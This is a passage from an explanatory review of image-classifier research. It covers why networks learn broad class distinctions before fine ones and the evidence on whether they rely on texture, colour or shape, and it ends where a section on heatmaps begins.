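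In this example, the broad distinction is learned first whenever the similarity between classes in the same pair, w, is greater than the similarity between classes in different pairs, c. The broad mode's eigenvalue, 1 + w − 2c, is then larger than the fine modes' eigenvalue, 1 − w. Larger groups make the broad mode stronger still. With ten animals and ten vehicles at the same similarities, the broad mode's eigenvalue is 6.2, and a fine distinction takes 5.6 times as long to learn as the broad one, instead of 2.6 times. This may help explain why the head start that Malashin and colleagues measured on ImageNet was greatest for large groups.

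An experiment with odd labels supports the idea that the pictures shape the order in which a network learns distinctions early in training. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. Partway through training, the features entering the final layer formed ten clusters, one for each original class, even though the network was never trained on the original labels. The clusters merged into five only later, and even then the researchers could use the features to recover the ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test pictures. When they instead split each class at random into two labels, the features also formed ten clusters first. The experiment concerned individual classes rather than groups such as animals, so it supports the assumption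 behind the four-class example but doesn't test the predicted order.

### The same answer for every picture

In the four-class example, the all-alike mode is only about 1.25 times as fast as the animal–vehicle mode, so the two stages overlap unless the initial weights are extremely small. Many real networks have biases, which separate the stages. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its sums, and it acts like an extra input that equals 1 for every picture. Rubruck and colleagues showed that this extra input strengthens the all-alike mode even if the bias starts at zero.

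In the example, a bias in the first layer adds 1 to every entry in the similarity table. The all-alike eigenvalue rises from 2.2 to 6.2, and the others stay the same because their patterns sum to zero. The all-alike mode is now about 2.1 times as fast as the animal–vehicle mode. The following table gives the outputs for a cat when every mode starts at strength 0.001.

| Time, in units of τ | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
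|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 35 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Rubruck and colleagues call the first stage the optimal constant solution, which is the best output a network can give if it must give the same output for every input. With squared error, this is the average of all the labels. They proved that when the all-alike pattern is a mode of both the input similarities and the label similarities, the corresponding mode is the strongest, so a deep linear network learns it first. Real images satisfy this condition only approximately.

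They then found that convolutional networks without bias terms, trained on handwritten digits, still moved toward the constant answer first. This early stage disappeared when they placed each class of digit in its own part of a larger image, so that pictures from different classes no longer had any active pixels in common. Ordinary pictures overlap enough to produce the stage, and the researchers found a similarly dominant pattern shared across images in CIFAR-10 and in a collection of celebrity photographs.

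In the same study, people spent three days learning which plants belonged to which planets, a task with the same family structure as the one given to the networks. Early on, they chose the most widely shared plants too often, as the networks did. The researchers replicated the result with a second group, but could not tell whether it was caused by the learners or by the similarity of the pictures.

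In the constant stage, all classes have nearly equal scores, which may help explain why a network's first predictions fall on hub classes. The next stage suggests why there might be several hubs. At (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), cat and dog are almost tied, so a slight advantage for "dog" would make the network call every animal a dog. Similarly, it might call every vehicle a truck. This would fit the hubs in Fröhlich's network, which seemed to correspond to broad kinds of picture. This explanation is an inference from the linear theory, and testing it would require recording a network's scores many times within its first epoch.

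### How far the theory carries over

Besides linearity, the exact solution assumes small initial weights, tiny updates, squared-error loss, and a hidden layer with enough units to represent every mode. The weights also have to line up with the modes. Jarvis and colleagues note that this usually happens quickly in practice, but nothing guarantees it.

Saxe and colleagues tested some of these assumptions in 2013. They trained networks on 32 items, each with 1,000 properties generated by a five-level family tree. The predicted curves closely matched those of linear networks with random initial weights. They also matched a network with a nonlinear operation between its layers reasonably well, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this match probably depends on the task.

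Jarvis and colleagues extended the theory to ReLU networks, which set negative activations to zero. This switches each unit on or off, so for any single picture the network acts like a linear network made up of the units that are on. In a small artificial task, a network could separate two classes with either a straight boundary or a more complicated one. They calculated how long each solution would take to learn, and the ReLU network behaved like the faster one. Simpler solutions are usually faster to learn, but when the gap between the classes was narrow, the complicated boundary was faster, and the network adopted it even though a straight one would have worked.

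The most recent extension, Bhandarkar and Hanin's *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), calculates how the first weight update changes each layer of an extremely wide linear network. Every layer gains one new direction, which reflects the relation between the inputs and the correct answers. The effect is 5 times as strong in the second layer as in the first and 14 times as strong in the third. The update improves predictions on new data only if the inputs vary strongly along a direction that matters for the task. If they vary equally in all directions, a well-tuned method with fixed features does at least as well. A network therefore begins by learning the most prominent useful pattern in the data, if there is one.

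Another gap between theory and practice is the loss. Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, which splits neatly into a broad and a fine part. If P(animal) is the sum of the probabilities of all the animal classes, then for a cat

−log P(cat) = −log P(animal) − log P(cat, given animal)

*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) uses this split to explain why training on detailed labels can improve broad classification. A network trained on the label "cat" also learns that the picture shows an animal, so it needs no separate labels for the broad distinction.

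Networks learn broad distinctions early even though these account for only a small part of the loss at the start of training. A network that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes equal probability has a loss of 6.9. For a picture of an animal, only 0.9 of that comes from failing to separate the 398 animal classes from the rest. The share of the loss therefore can't explain why broad distinctions are learned first. The order fits the idea that the evidence for them is stronger and more consistent across pictures.

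### Averages first, then finer statistics

Researchers have also tested what real networks use early in training by describing pictures with statistics of increasing complexity. The simplest is the mean, which for a class is its average picture. The next is the covariance, which measures how pairs of pixel values vary together. Higher-order statistics describe relations among three or more pixels and contain much of the information about edges and shapes.

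*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) begins with a single artificial neuron trained to separate two rectangular clouds of points. At first, the neuron's boundary depended only on the difference between the two means. Training then tilted the boundary to account for the covariances, and finally moved it to the best position using higher-order statistics. The boundary reflected increasingly complicated facts about the data even though it remained a straight line throughout.

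They then built imitations of CIFAR-10 that preserved some statistics and lost others. One contained blurry noise images with the right mean and covariance for each class but no higher-order structure. Two others, each more realistic than the last, came from image generators. They trained a ResNet-18 on each imitation, starting from the same weights, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 pictures. As long as it does as well as a network trained on real pictures, the statistics missing from the imitation have not yet affected accuracy.

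| Training pictures | Weight updates before accuracy fell behind | Equivalent in epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mean and covariance only | About 50 | 0.1 |
| Less realistic generator | About 1,000 | 2.6 |
| More realistic generator | About 2,000 | 5.1 |

The pattern also appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It appeared in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet too, so it doesn't depend on starting from random weights. Refinetti and colleagues did not test ImageNet as the new task because they would have needed an image generator for each of its 1,000 classes.

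One experiment tested a broad distinction. The researchers put cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses in one group and planes, cars, ships, trucks and birds in the other. Birds went with the vehicles because pictures of birds and ships both tend to have blue backgrounds. They made one imitation of the pictures with a single mean and covariance for each group, and another with a separate mean and covariance for each of the ten classes. A small convolutional network trained on the first imitation matched one trained on real pictures for as many updates as a network trained on the second did. The details of individual classes therefore didn't help the network make the broad distinction early in training, although they did help later.

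In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training networks on real pictures and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they gave pictures of one class the mean and covariance of another, changing the pictures as little as possible. A simpler version of this edit gave a photograph of a Pekinese dog the pixel values typical of goldfish pictures. The grass became a darker green and the fur took on a reddish tint, but a person would still see a dog.

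When pictures were edited to have the statistics of another class, networks early in training often assigned them to that class. A ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, did this with more than 40% of the CIFAR-10 pictures after about 1,000 updates, against 10% for guessing. By the end of training, the rate often fell below 10%, as expected if a network recognises the original object. Another test used noise that kept only the simple statistics of each class. On some datasets, a few networks early in training were more accurate on noise that kept only the typical values of each pixel than on real pictures.

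The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about timing. Refinetti and colleagues found that means and covariances explained all of a network's accuracy for only about the first 50 updates. Belrose and colleagues tested how long these statistics can sway a network's answers, and found that their influence peaked after about 1,000 updates. A network can learn to use finer information and still be misled by colour. The training procedures also differed, since Belrose and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 updates, which made the early ones small.

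This research suggests why classifiers confuse cats and dogs early in training. If the two classes have similar average pictures and covariances, a network that relies on those statistics can't separate them well, but it can separate either from ships on blue water. By the same reasoning, it should also confuse birds with planes or ships, which have similar background colours but are unrelated in meaning. Neither study measured confusions between particular pairs of classes, so this remains a prediction. The results also don't show that networks begin with texture or with colour alone, because both affect the mean and covariance.

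An earlier paper, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), similarly found that networks first learn what is essentially a linear classifier and only later learn more complicated rules. The paper left open why this happens and how best to measure complexity.

### Smooth functions first

Other researchers describe simplicity in terms of frequency. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks learn low-frequency functions first, a tendency called spectral bias. A classifier is a function that turns pictures into scores. It has a low frequency if the scores change gradually as the picture changes, and a high frequency if small changes to the picture make the scores rise and fall repeatedly.

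The frequency of a function is different from the frequency of image content. In a picture, low frequencies are broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies are fine details such as hairs. A score that rises steadily with the amount of fine fur in a picture is a low-frequency function of high-frequency content. The reverse is also possible, as when a score switches between "cat" and "dog" with every small increase in overall brightness. Spectral bias therefore doesn't imply that a network learns to use blurry shapes before details. Consistent with this, Malashin and colleagues found that early group accuracy depended on fine detail as much as exact-class accuracy did.

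*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured whether image classifiers learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. The researchers made some CIFAR-10 labels less certain, by an amount that rose and fell in a wave as the image's overall intensity increased, and tracked when networks learned the wave. The networks learned slow waves almost immediately but did not learn the fastest ones within 250 epochs.

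The researchers also blended one picture gradually into another and recorded how the network's output changed. With more training, the output changed more abruptly between pictures of different classes and more smoothly between pictures of the same class. Training therefore made the function the network computed more complicated mainly at the boundaries between classes. On ImageNet, the output of many networks fluctuated more rapidly within classes whose pictures varied more.

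Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions first, could contribute to the broad-to-fine order. In the four-class example, the cat and dog prototypes are half as far apart as the cat and truck prototypes, so the scores must change twice as steeply to separate cat from dog completely. A smooth early function would therefore separate the distant classes first. This argument depends on distances between pictures, and raw pixel distances are a poor guide to which real classes look alike.

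Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that the training of very wide networks splits into separate directions, much as in the theory of modes. Each direction's eigenvalue sets how fast it is learned. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, smoother functions have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

The two kinds of frequency are distinct but related in practice. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that networks most readily learned functions of the low image frequencies that dominate natural pictures. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. They made the models' functions smoother and measured how much the scores responded to coarse and fine image content. Smoother functions were less sensitive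 to fine content. In one model, the response to fine content fell from 2.06 to 1.33, while the response to coarse content barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.22. However, the experiment compared finished models with different settings, so it doesn't show which content a network learns first.

### Simple patterns or common ones

One objection applies to all these accounts. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that networks may simply learn the most common patterns first. Simple patterns might happen to be common because of what natural pictures are like or how people collect them. Biderman and colleagues also point out that the work on means and covariances concerns the data, while spectral bias concerns the learned function, and that neither straightforwardly generalises the other.

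A comparison by Malashin and colleagues rules out one version of this objection. The network learned random groups much more slowly than the real groups, even though their labels were equally common, so label frequency can't explain the difference. The frequency of visual patterns still might, because fur appears in many pictures of animals and few pictures of artefacts.

In the linear theory, how fast a network learns to separate two classes depends on both how common and how similar they are. The strength of a mode is an average over the training set, so a distinction that concerns more pictures is stronger. Suppose cats and dogs make up 80% of the training pictures in the four-class example instead of half. The network then learns to separate them about 1.6 times as fast, although the pictures are no simpler. If the classes stay equally common but the similarity between cats and dogs falls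 from 0.8 to 0.6, the network learns the distinction about 1.4 times as fast. To find out how much each factor matters in real classifiers, researchers would have to vary how often a visual pattern appears and how complex it is, changing one while holding the other fixed.

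## Whether classifiers rely on texture, colour or shape

Confusion matrices show that networks mix up cats and dogs, and learning theory suggests this is because the pictures are similar. To find out which visual property makes them similar, researchers alter photographs so that one kind of visual information is missing or suggests the wrong class. After one such experiment in 2018, texture became the standard answer. Later experiments have cast doubt on that answer and drawn attention to small pieces of shape, such as eyes and ears. Most of this work measures accuracy over many classes, so it is better evidence about recognition in general than about why a network confuses two particular classes.

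### Four kinds of cue

Researchers refer to texture, colour and shape as cues. Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or scales. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts as a texture even though a single bottle has a shape. Colour is the hue of a region, whatever its layout. Global shape is the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts, and local shape is the form of one part, such as an ear or a wheel. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an iPod and a comic book, which have the same rectangular global shape but differ in local shape.

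Texture, colour and shape overlap. A leopard's coat is a texture made of small shapes, and an eye seen from far away is little more than a dark spot. Studies separate the three cues differently, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues built the cue-conflict test from pictures whose texture and shape belong to different classes. They made the pictures with style transfer, which keeps the contours of one photograph and repaints it with the surface of another. In their best-known example, a cat has the skin of an elephant. The test has 1,280 pictures covering 16 everyday categories, including cat, dog, bear, car and truck. The researchers used only source photographs that all four of the networks they tested had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

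The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = N(shape) / [N(shape) + N(texture)]

where N(shape) is the number of pictures for which the answer matches the shape, and N(texture) is the number for which it matches the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave the image of a cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and the next most probable classes were a lemur and a black swan.

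Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks and people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have almost no texture. The networks did much worse than the people. The researchers considered this weaker evidence, because networks often fail on any picture that looks very different from their training photographs.

Another result suggested that networks could classify pictures without using global shape. BagNets are modified ResNets that classify a picture from small patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. With patches only 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right ImageNet class among its top five predictions for 70% of pictures, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. On this version, the same kind of BagNet reached only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on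 the repainted pictures reached 79%, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose from 22% to 81%, which shows that the same architecture can learn to rely on either texture or shape.

### How training produces the preference

To find the cause of texture bias, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether texture is easier for networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting shapes and textures, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set consisted of large letters (the shape) made up of many copies of a different small letter (the texture), so the two cues were equally legible apart from their size. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples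 and in less time.

The usual way of preparing training pictures mattered more. Engineers commonly show a network random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the photograph. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no outline. Replacing random crops with a fixed central crop raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Randomly changing the colours and adding blur and noise also raised it, and the effects added up. When all these changes were combined with larger crops and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

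Hermann and colleagues also tested whether ImageNet's labels cause networks to rely on texture. The dataset contains many dog breeds with similar bodies, so learning the labels might force a network to rely on the coat. A normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.9%, compared with 37.0% for one that had learned its features without labels through SimCLR, which matches altered copies of the same picture. But a network trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way reached 40.4%, so the alterations explain the difference better than the labels do.

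A network that favours texture can still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It identified the shape class of 77.9% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture class of 65.6%. For ResNet-50, it was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. In both networks, shape was harder to decode from later layers. A network can thus detect a feature that would separate two classes but give it too little weight in the class scores to prevent a mistake.

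### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute what the cue-conflict test measures. They make three criticisms of its design:

- The repainted surfaces carry more than texture. They bring along the colours of the second object and pieces of its contours, so an answer of "elephant" may depend on any of these.
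- Style transfer repaints the background as well as the object. The texture class therefore fills the whole picture, while the shape class occupies only part of it. Convolutional networks add up evidence over all positions, which gives texture an advantage.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes. These may have led people to answer by shape, especially when they were unsure.

They also object to forcing a choice between two cues, because a network may follow the more conspicuous cue when the two conflict but depend on the other in ordinary photographs. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Using a 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges,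 and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

The test set had 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories. Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph and answered by clicking on written names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The "modern" ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but was trained with a newer procedure that alters the training pictures more strongly and runs for longer.

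| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

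The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without texture but lost nearly three-quarters of it without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. Network design also seems to matter, because some networks with modern training, such as MobileNetV3, were as fragile as the standard ResNet-50. CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text, came closest to people.

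The accuracy percentages do not compare texture and local shape evenly. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, so some of the 80% accuracy "without texture" may come from the remaining texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. Networks whose training included pictures with blocks cut out may cope better with these edges, which could explain part of the modern networks' advantage.

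The choice of photographs limits the conclusions further. Most were those that a trained ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and the researchers added others by hand only where a category had too few. Such pictures probably contain several cues that agree, so a network can lose one and still answer correctly. The results are weak evidence about the unclear pictures that networks get wrong, or about networks early in training. The test also used broad categories, so a network that mistook a terrier for a spaniel after smoothing would still have answered "dog" correctly.

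### Unreadable textures and misleading ratios

Kim and colleagues found a more basic fault in the cue-conflict pictures: people often can't recognise the cues. They showed 22 people examples, then asked them to name the shape class and texture class of each picture. The participants named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. Hermann and colleagues had noticed something similar in the data from Geirhos's original study. Participants given instructions that favoured texture identified the texture class only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing. People's strong shape bias may therefore be partly due to their failure to recognise the textures.

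Style transfer may be part of the problem. It describes a texture by how strongly pairs of channels in a network respond together. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such descriptions match human categories such as "striped" or "woven". The researchers automatically grouped 5,640 texture pictures using the descriptions from 12 networks. The best grouping recovered only about half of the information in the human labels. A surface that matches elephant skin by this measure may therefore not look like elephant skin to a person.

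Kim and colleagues also object that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either shape or texture. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. In one of Hermann's experiments, training ResNet-50 with a filter that emphasises edges raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 24.8%. The share of pictures it classified by shape rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%, while the share it classified by texture fell from 48.4% to 38.9%.

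The test also allows only 16 answers, although the networks distinguish 1,000 classes. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000, convolutional networks on average chose the shape class for 4% of the pictures and the texture class for 21%. With only 16 allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. Most of the apparent use of shape therefore appeared only after the researchers excluded answers that the networks had scored higher.

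Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. It has ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Shape pictures are white contours on a black background. Texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside the object, without its outline. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. A network's score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among all 1,000, so a correct class ranked second counts as 0.5 and one ranked hundredth as 0.01. The two scores show how well the network uses each cue, and dividing one by their sum shows which it uses better.

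On this scale, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost even, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. This agrees with Burgert's conclusion that the network doesn't depend strongly on texture. However, Kim and colleagues chose classes for which one cue is especially informative, so their benchmark measures whether a network can use a clear texture or a clear outline, not which one it uses in an ordinary photograph of a cat.

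Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert's method, arguing that it doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still relies on ratios. The first objection fits the incomplete smoothing described above. The second is only partly fair, because Burgert and colleagues compare each network with its own performance on unaltered pictures and report every cue separately.

They also compared the benchmarks on 32 versions of ResNet-50. Some of these were trained in ways intended to strengthen their use of shape, such as on pictures with contradictory textures. REFINED-BIAS recorded a shift toward shape for each such type of training, while Burgert's method did not do so reliably. This favours REFINED-BIAS only if the training worked as intended, and whether it did is one of the things a benchmark should establish.

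### What survives of the texture claim

The original observation still holds for images in which style transfer has put the surface of one object on the outline of another. Standard networks trained on ImageNet usually predict the class of the surface, while people usually name the class of the outline. But networks of the same design can rely on either cue, depending on how they were trained, which contradicts the broader claim that convolutional networks are texture recognisers by nature. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use, made little difference in Hermann's experiments. The shape bias was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution.

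The features a classifier relies on also depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images were most sensitive to the loss of texture, while those trained on medical images were most sensitive to the loss of colour. Fields and housing estates have characteristic textures, and colour is important in diagnosing skin lesions and stained tissue.

The studies conflict less if texture and local shape are grouped together as local detail. The repainted surfaces in the cue-conflict test contained both. A standard ResNet-50 also kept most of its accuracy when images were cut into nine large pieces and shuffled, but lost most of it when the pieces were small enough to cut through ears and wheels. BagNets can recognise many classes from even smaller patches, though an ordinary network doesn't necessarily use them in the same way. People also coped well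 with nine shuffled pieces, so tolerance for disrupted global shape isn't unique to networks.

A classifier that relies on local detail would be likely to confuse cats and dogs, because the two share many details. But the cue-conflict test can't show this. It pairs a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, whereas real cats and dogs have similar outlines and coats. Explaining why classifiers confuse them requires knowing how errors between two classes change when a cue changes.

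### Where the errors go when colour is missing

Alsallakh and colleagues converted ImageNet's validation images to greyscale and classified them again with GoogLeNet. The effect varied greatly between classes.

| Group or class | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lifeboats | −84 |
| Dishes of food | −67 |
| Fruits | −60 |
| Tennis balls | −58 |
| Jack-o'-lanterns | −48 |
| Vegetables | −43 |
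| Lipsticks | −42 |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3 |
| Electronic equipment | 0 |
| Seats | 0 |

Vehicles and seats come in many colours, so training does not teach a network to rely on colour for them. Lifeboats and tennis balls have distinctive shapes, but the network came to depend on their colour because it hardly varied within each class's training pictures. For strawberries, Alsallakh and colleagues identified the four most relevant detectors in one of the network's middle layers. The first responded to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and the last to roughly triangular natural objects. Greyscale and unripe strawberries did not activate the first detector, and the network often misclassified them.

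In the greyscale tests of Geirhos and Burgert, by contrast, networks lost little or no accuracy, probably because the classes were different. Their 16 categories include animals, vehicles and household objects but no food. Average accuracy can also stay high when a network depends completely on colour for some classes.

GoogLeNet mistook greyscale pictures of food mainly for tableware, cookware, containers, coverings, fungi and fish, rather than for similar foods. It had therefore been using colour to tell food from quite different things, many of which tend to appear in the same photographs. Without colour, it made broad errors of the kind that normally disappear early in training. Two classes that share a colour, by contrast, should be harder to tell apart when the colour is present. Alsallakh and colleagues mention green snakes as a class that needs its colour to stand out from similar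 ones, but they did not measure how often colour causes a mix-up. A more direct test is to change the colour in pictures of two classes that a network already confuses, as Fröhlich and colleagues did with maple and oak leaves.

### Texture in misclassified pictures

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) examined the role of texture in real mistakes in *Err on the Side of Texture*. They started with pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified as honeycombs. The objects were unrelated to bees, but the pictures all contained similar patterns. An earlier study by Hoak and McDaniel had shown that networks link textures to object classes, sometimes unexpectedly. For instance, the networks linked waffle patterns to "waffle iron" and polka dots to "shower curtain".

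In the new study, researchers ran 362,880 artificial pictures of 56 textures through the network and recorded which of the 1,000 object classes it predicted for each texture. This gave every texture a profile, with high values for classes closely tied to it. To find the texture in an ordinary photograph, they compared the network's probabilities for the photograph with all 56 profiles and picked the closest match.

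Hoak and colleagues applied this to ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 natural photographs that ImageNet-trained networks tend to misclassify with high confidence. In more than 90% of the photographs, the texture they identified was not the most common one for the true class. In up to 60%, it was the most common one for the class the network wrongly chose. They conclude that misplaced textures explain these errors.

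That conclusion is too strong, because the method is partly circular. It infers the texture from the network's output instead of measuring it in the pixels. If a network labelled a photograph of a lizard "honeycomb" because of the lizard's outline, its probabilities would still resemble the profile for honeycomb patterns, and the method would report a honeycomb texture. The same problem affects their finding that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was up to 66 percentage points higher when the picture contained its class's usual texture. A correct classification makes the method more likely to report that texture.

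Human judgments give the method some support. Ten graduate students each chose the best of four texture names for 200 ordinary ImageNet pictures. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". However, the students did not label the misclassified photographs, which are the ones that make circularity a problem.

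The study also provides little evidence about cats and dogs. It uses 56 textures for 1,000 classes, so each texture is typical of about 18 classes on average. Hoak and colleagues expected mistakes between close relatives, such as the great white shark and the tiger shark, to involve a texture that suits both classes. They found very few such cases in ImageNet-A, whose photographs come from a search for striking failures. Cats and dogs would probably both count as hairy, and the method is too coarse to show whether the hair caused the error.

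Fine differences in texture can also prevent confusion. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard network with one whose filters were spread over a wider area, which favours shape. For each task, they trained only a new final layer on each network. The shape-oriented network did slightly better than the standard one on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% against 92.9%), but much worse on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%).

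Sawada and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of texture. But on a set of pure textures, the network scored 46.8%, against 46.6% for the standard one. It may instead have lost other small details, such as the form of the ears or muzzle. Either way, detail that helps a network recognise any dog isn't enough to separate the breeds, and a network that picks up only the coarser part of that detail should confuse them.

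### Cues over the course of training

If networks relied on texture early in training and on shape later, this could help explain why they come to confuse similar animals less often. Hermann and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test repeatedly while training two copies of Inception-ResNet v2, a large convolutional network, one on random crops and the other on central crops. In both, the share of pictures classified by texture peaked very early and then declined. The copy trained on central crops classified more pictures by shape than the other copy at every stage.

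The early peak in texture answers fits the finding by Belrose and colleagues that simple image statistics influence a network's answers most early in training. It is weak evidence for a general move from texture to shape, because all the faults of the cue-conflict pictures apply here too and both runs used the same architecture. The later decline may also occur because the network learns more exactly what elephant skin looks like, so that an imperfect imitation no longer passes for it, even if the network relies on texture as much as before. The experiment with large and small letters counts against a fixed order, because neither network in it learned the small letters faster. Hermann and colleagues also did not record which classes the network confused at each stage, so there is no evidence connecting the peak in texture answers to errors between cats and dogs.

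### Eyes, heads and poses

Faces are a likely shared feature, since cats, dogs and many other mammals have two forward-facing eyes above a nose. Networks do learn to detect such parts. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes a tool for inspecting channels, with examples including one channel that responds to dogs' eyes and deeper ones that respond to a dog's head or body. It also reports that different kinds of cat activated many of the same channels, as did different kinds of shark.

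Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues present the eye channel as one that responds to one class and may help to identify it. If it responds to dogs' eyes but not to cats' eyes, it distinguishes the two classes and should reduce confusion between them. The demonstration used only a few pictures from five classes, too few to establish how the channel responds to other animals. Names such as "eye detector" also need caution, because in a count by Molnar, which they cite, 193 of the 512 channels in one layer of a VGG network had no recognisable meaning.

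Alsallakh and colleagues ranked the detectors in a middle layer of GoogLeNet by how well each separated wheeled vehicles from everything else. Some of the detectors that responded to vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, and the researchers concluded that these detect a pose common to both groups. The network relies heavily on pose. When they rotated the pictures by 90 degrees, accuracy fell by 55 percentage points for vehicles and 45 for hoofed mammals, but by only 4 for invertebrates, which appear at all angles in the training pictures.

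Networks rarely mistake mammals for vehicles, so a shared detector is not enough to make a network confuse two classes. A horse and a cart may share a pose, but they still differ in fur, legs and wheels.

To blame a particular error on shared eyes or heads, researchers would have to show that the detector for those features responds to both classes, that it raises both scores by similar amounts, and that the error rate changes when they alter the eyes or head in the pictures or strengthen the features that differ between the classes. The studies of channels show at most the first of these. No experiment described here has measured how many confusions between cats and dogs come from shared facial features.

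Some evidence suggests that networks can confuse cats and dogs without relying on faces. The permuted pictures in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* contained no eyes or heads to detect, yet the network still mixed up cats and dogs more than any other pair. It may have done so for different reasons than a network trained on ordinary pictures. But its errors show that two classes can be hard to separate by colour and brightness alone, and an ordinary network may face the same difficulty early in training, before it has learned to detect eyes.

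## Comparing heatmaps for the true class and the predicted class

When a network mistakes one class for another, the heatmaps for the two classes often cover nearly the same area. This overlap explains little about the error, as a worked example with four regions shows. Maps of the difference between the two classes explain it better, but they also have limits.

### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

The simplest kind of heatmap measures how much a class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the score near a given photograph by a linear function of its pixel values I:

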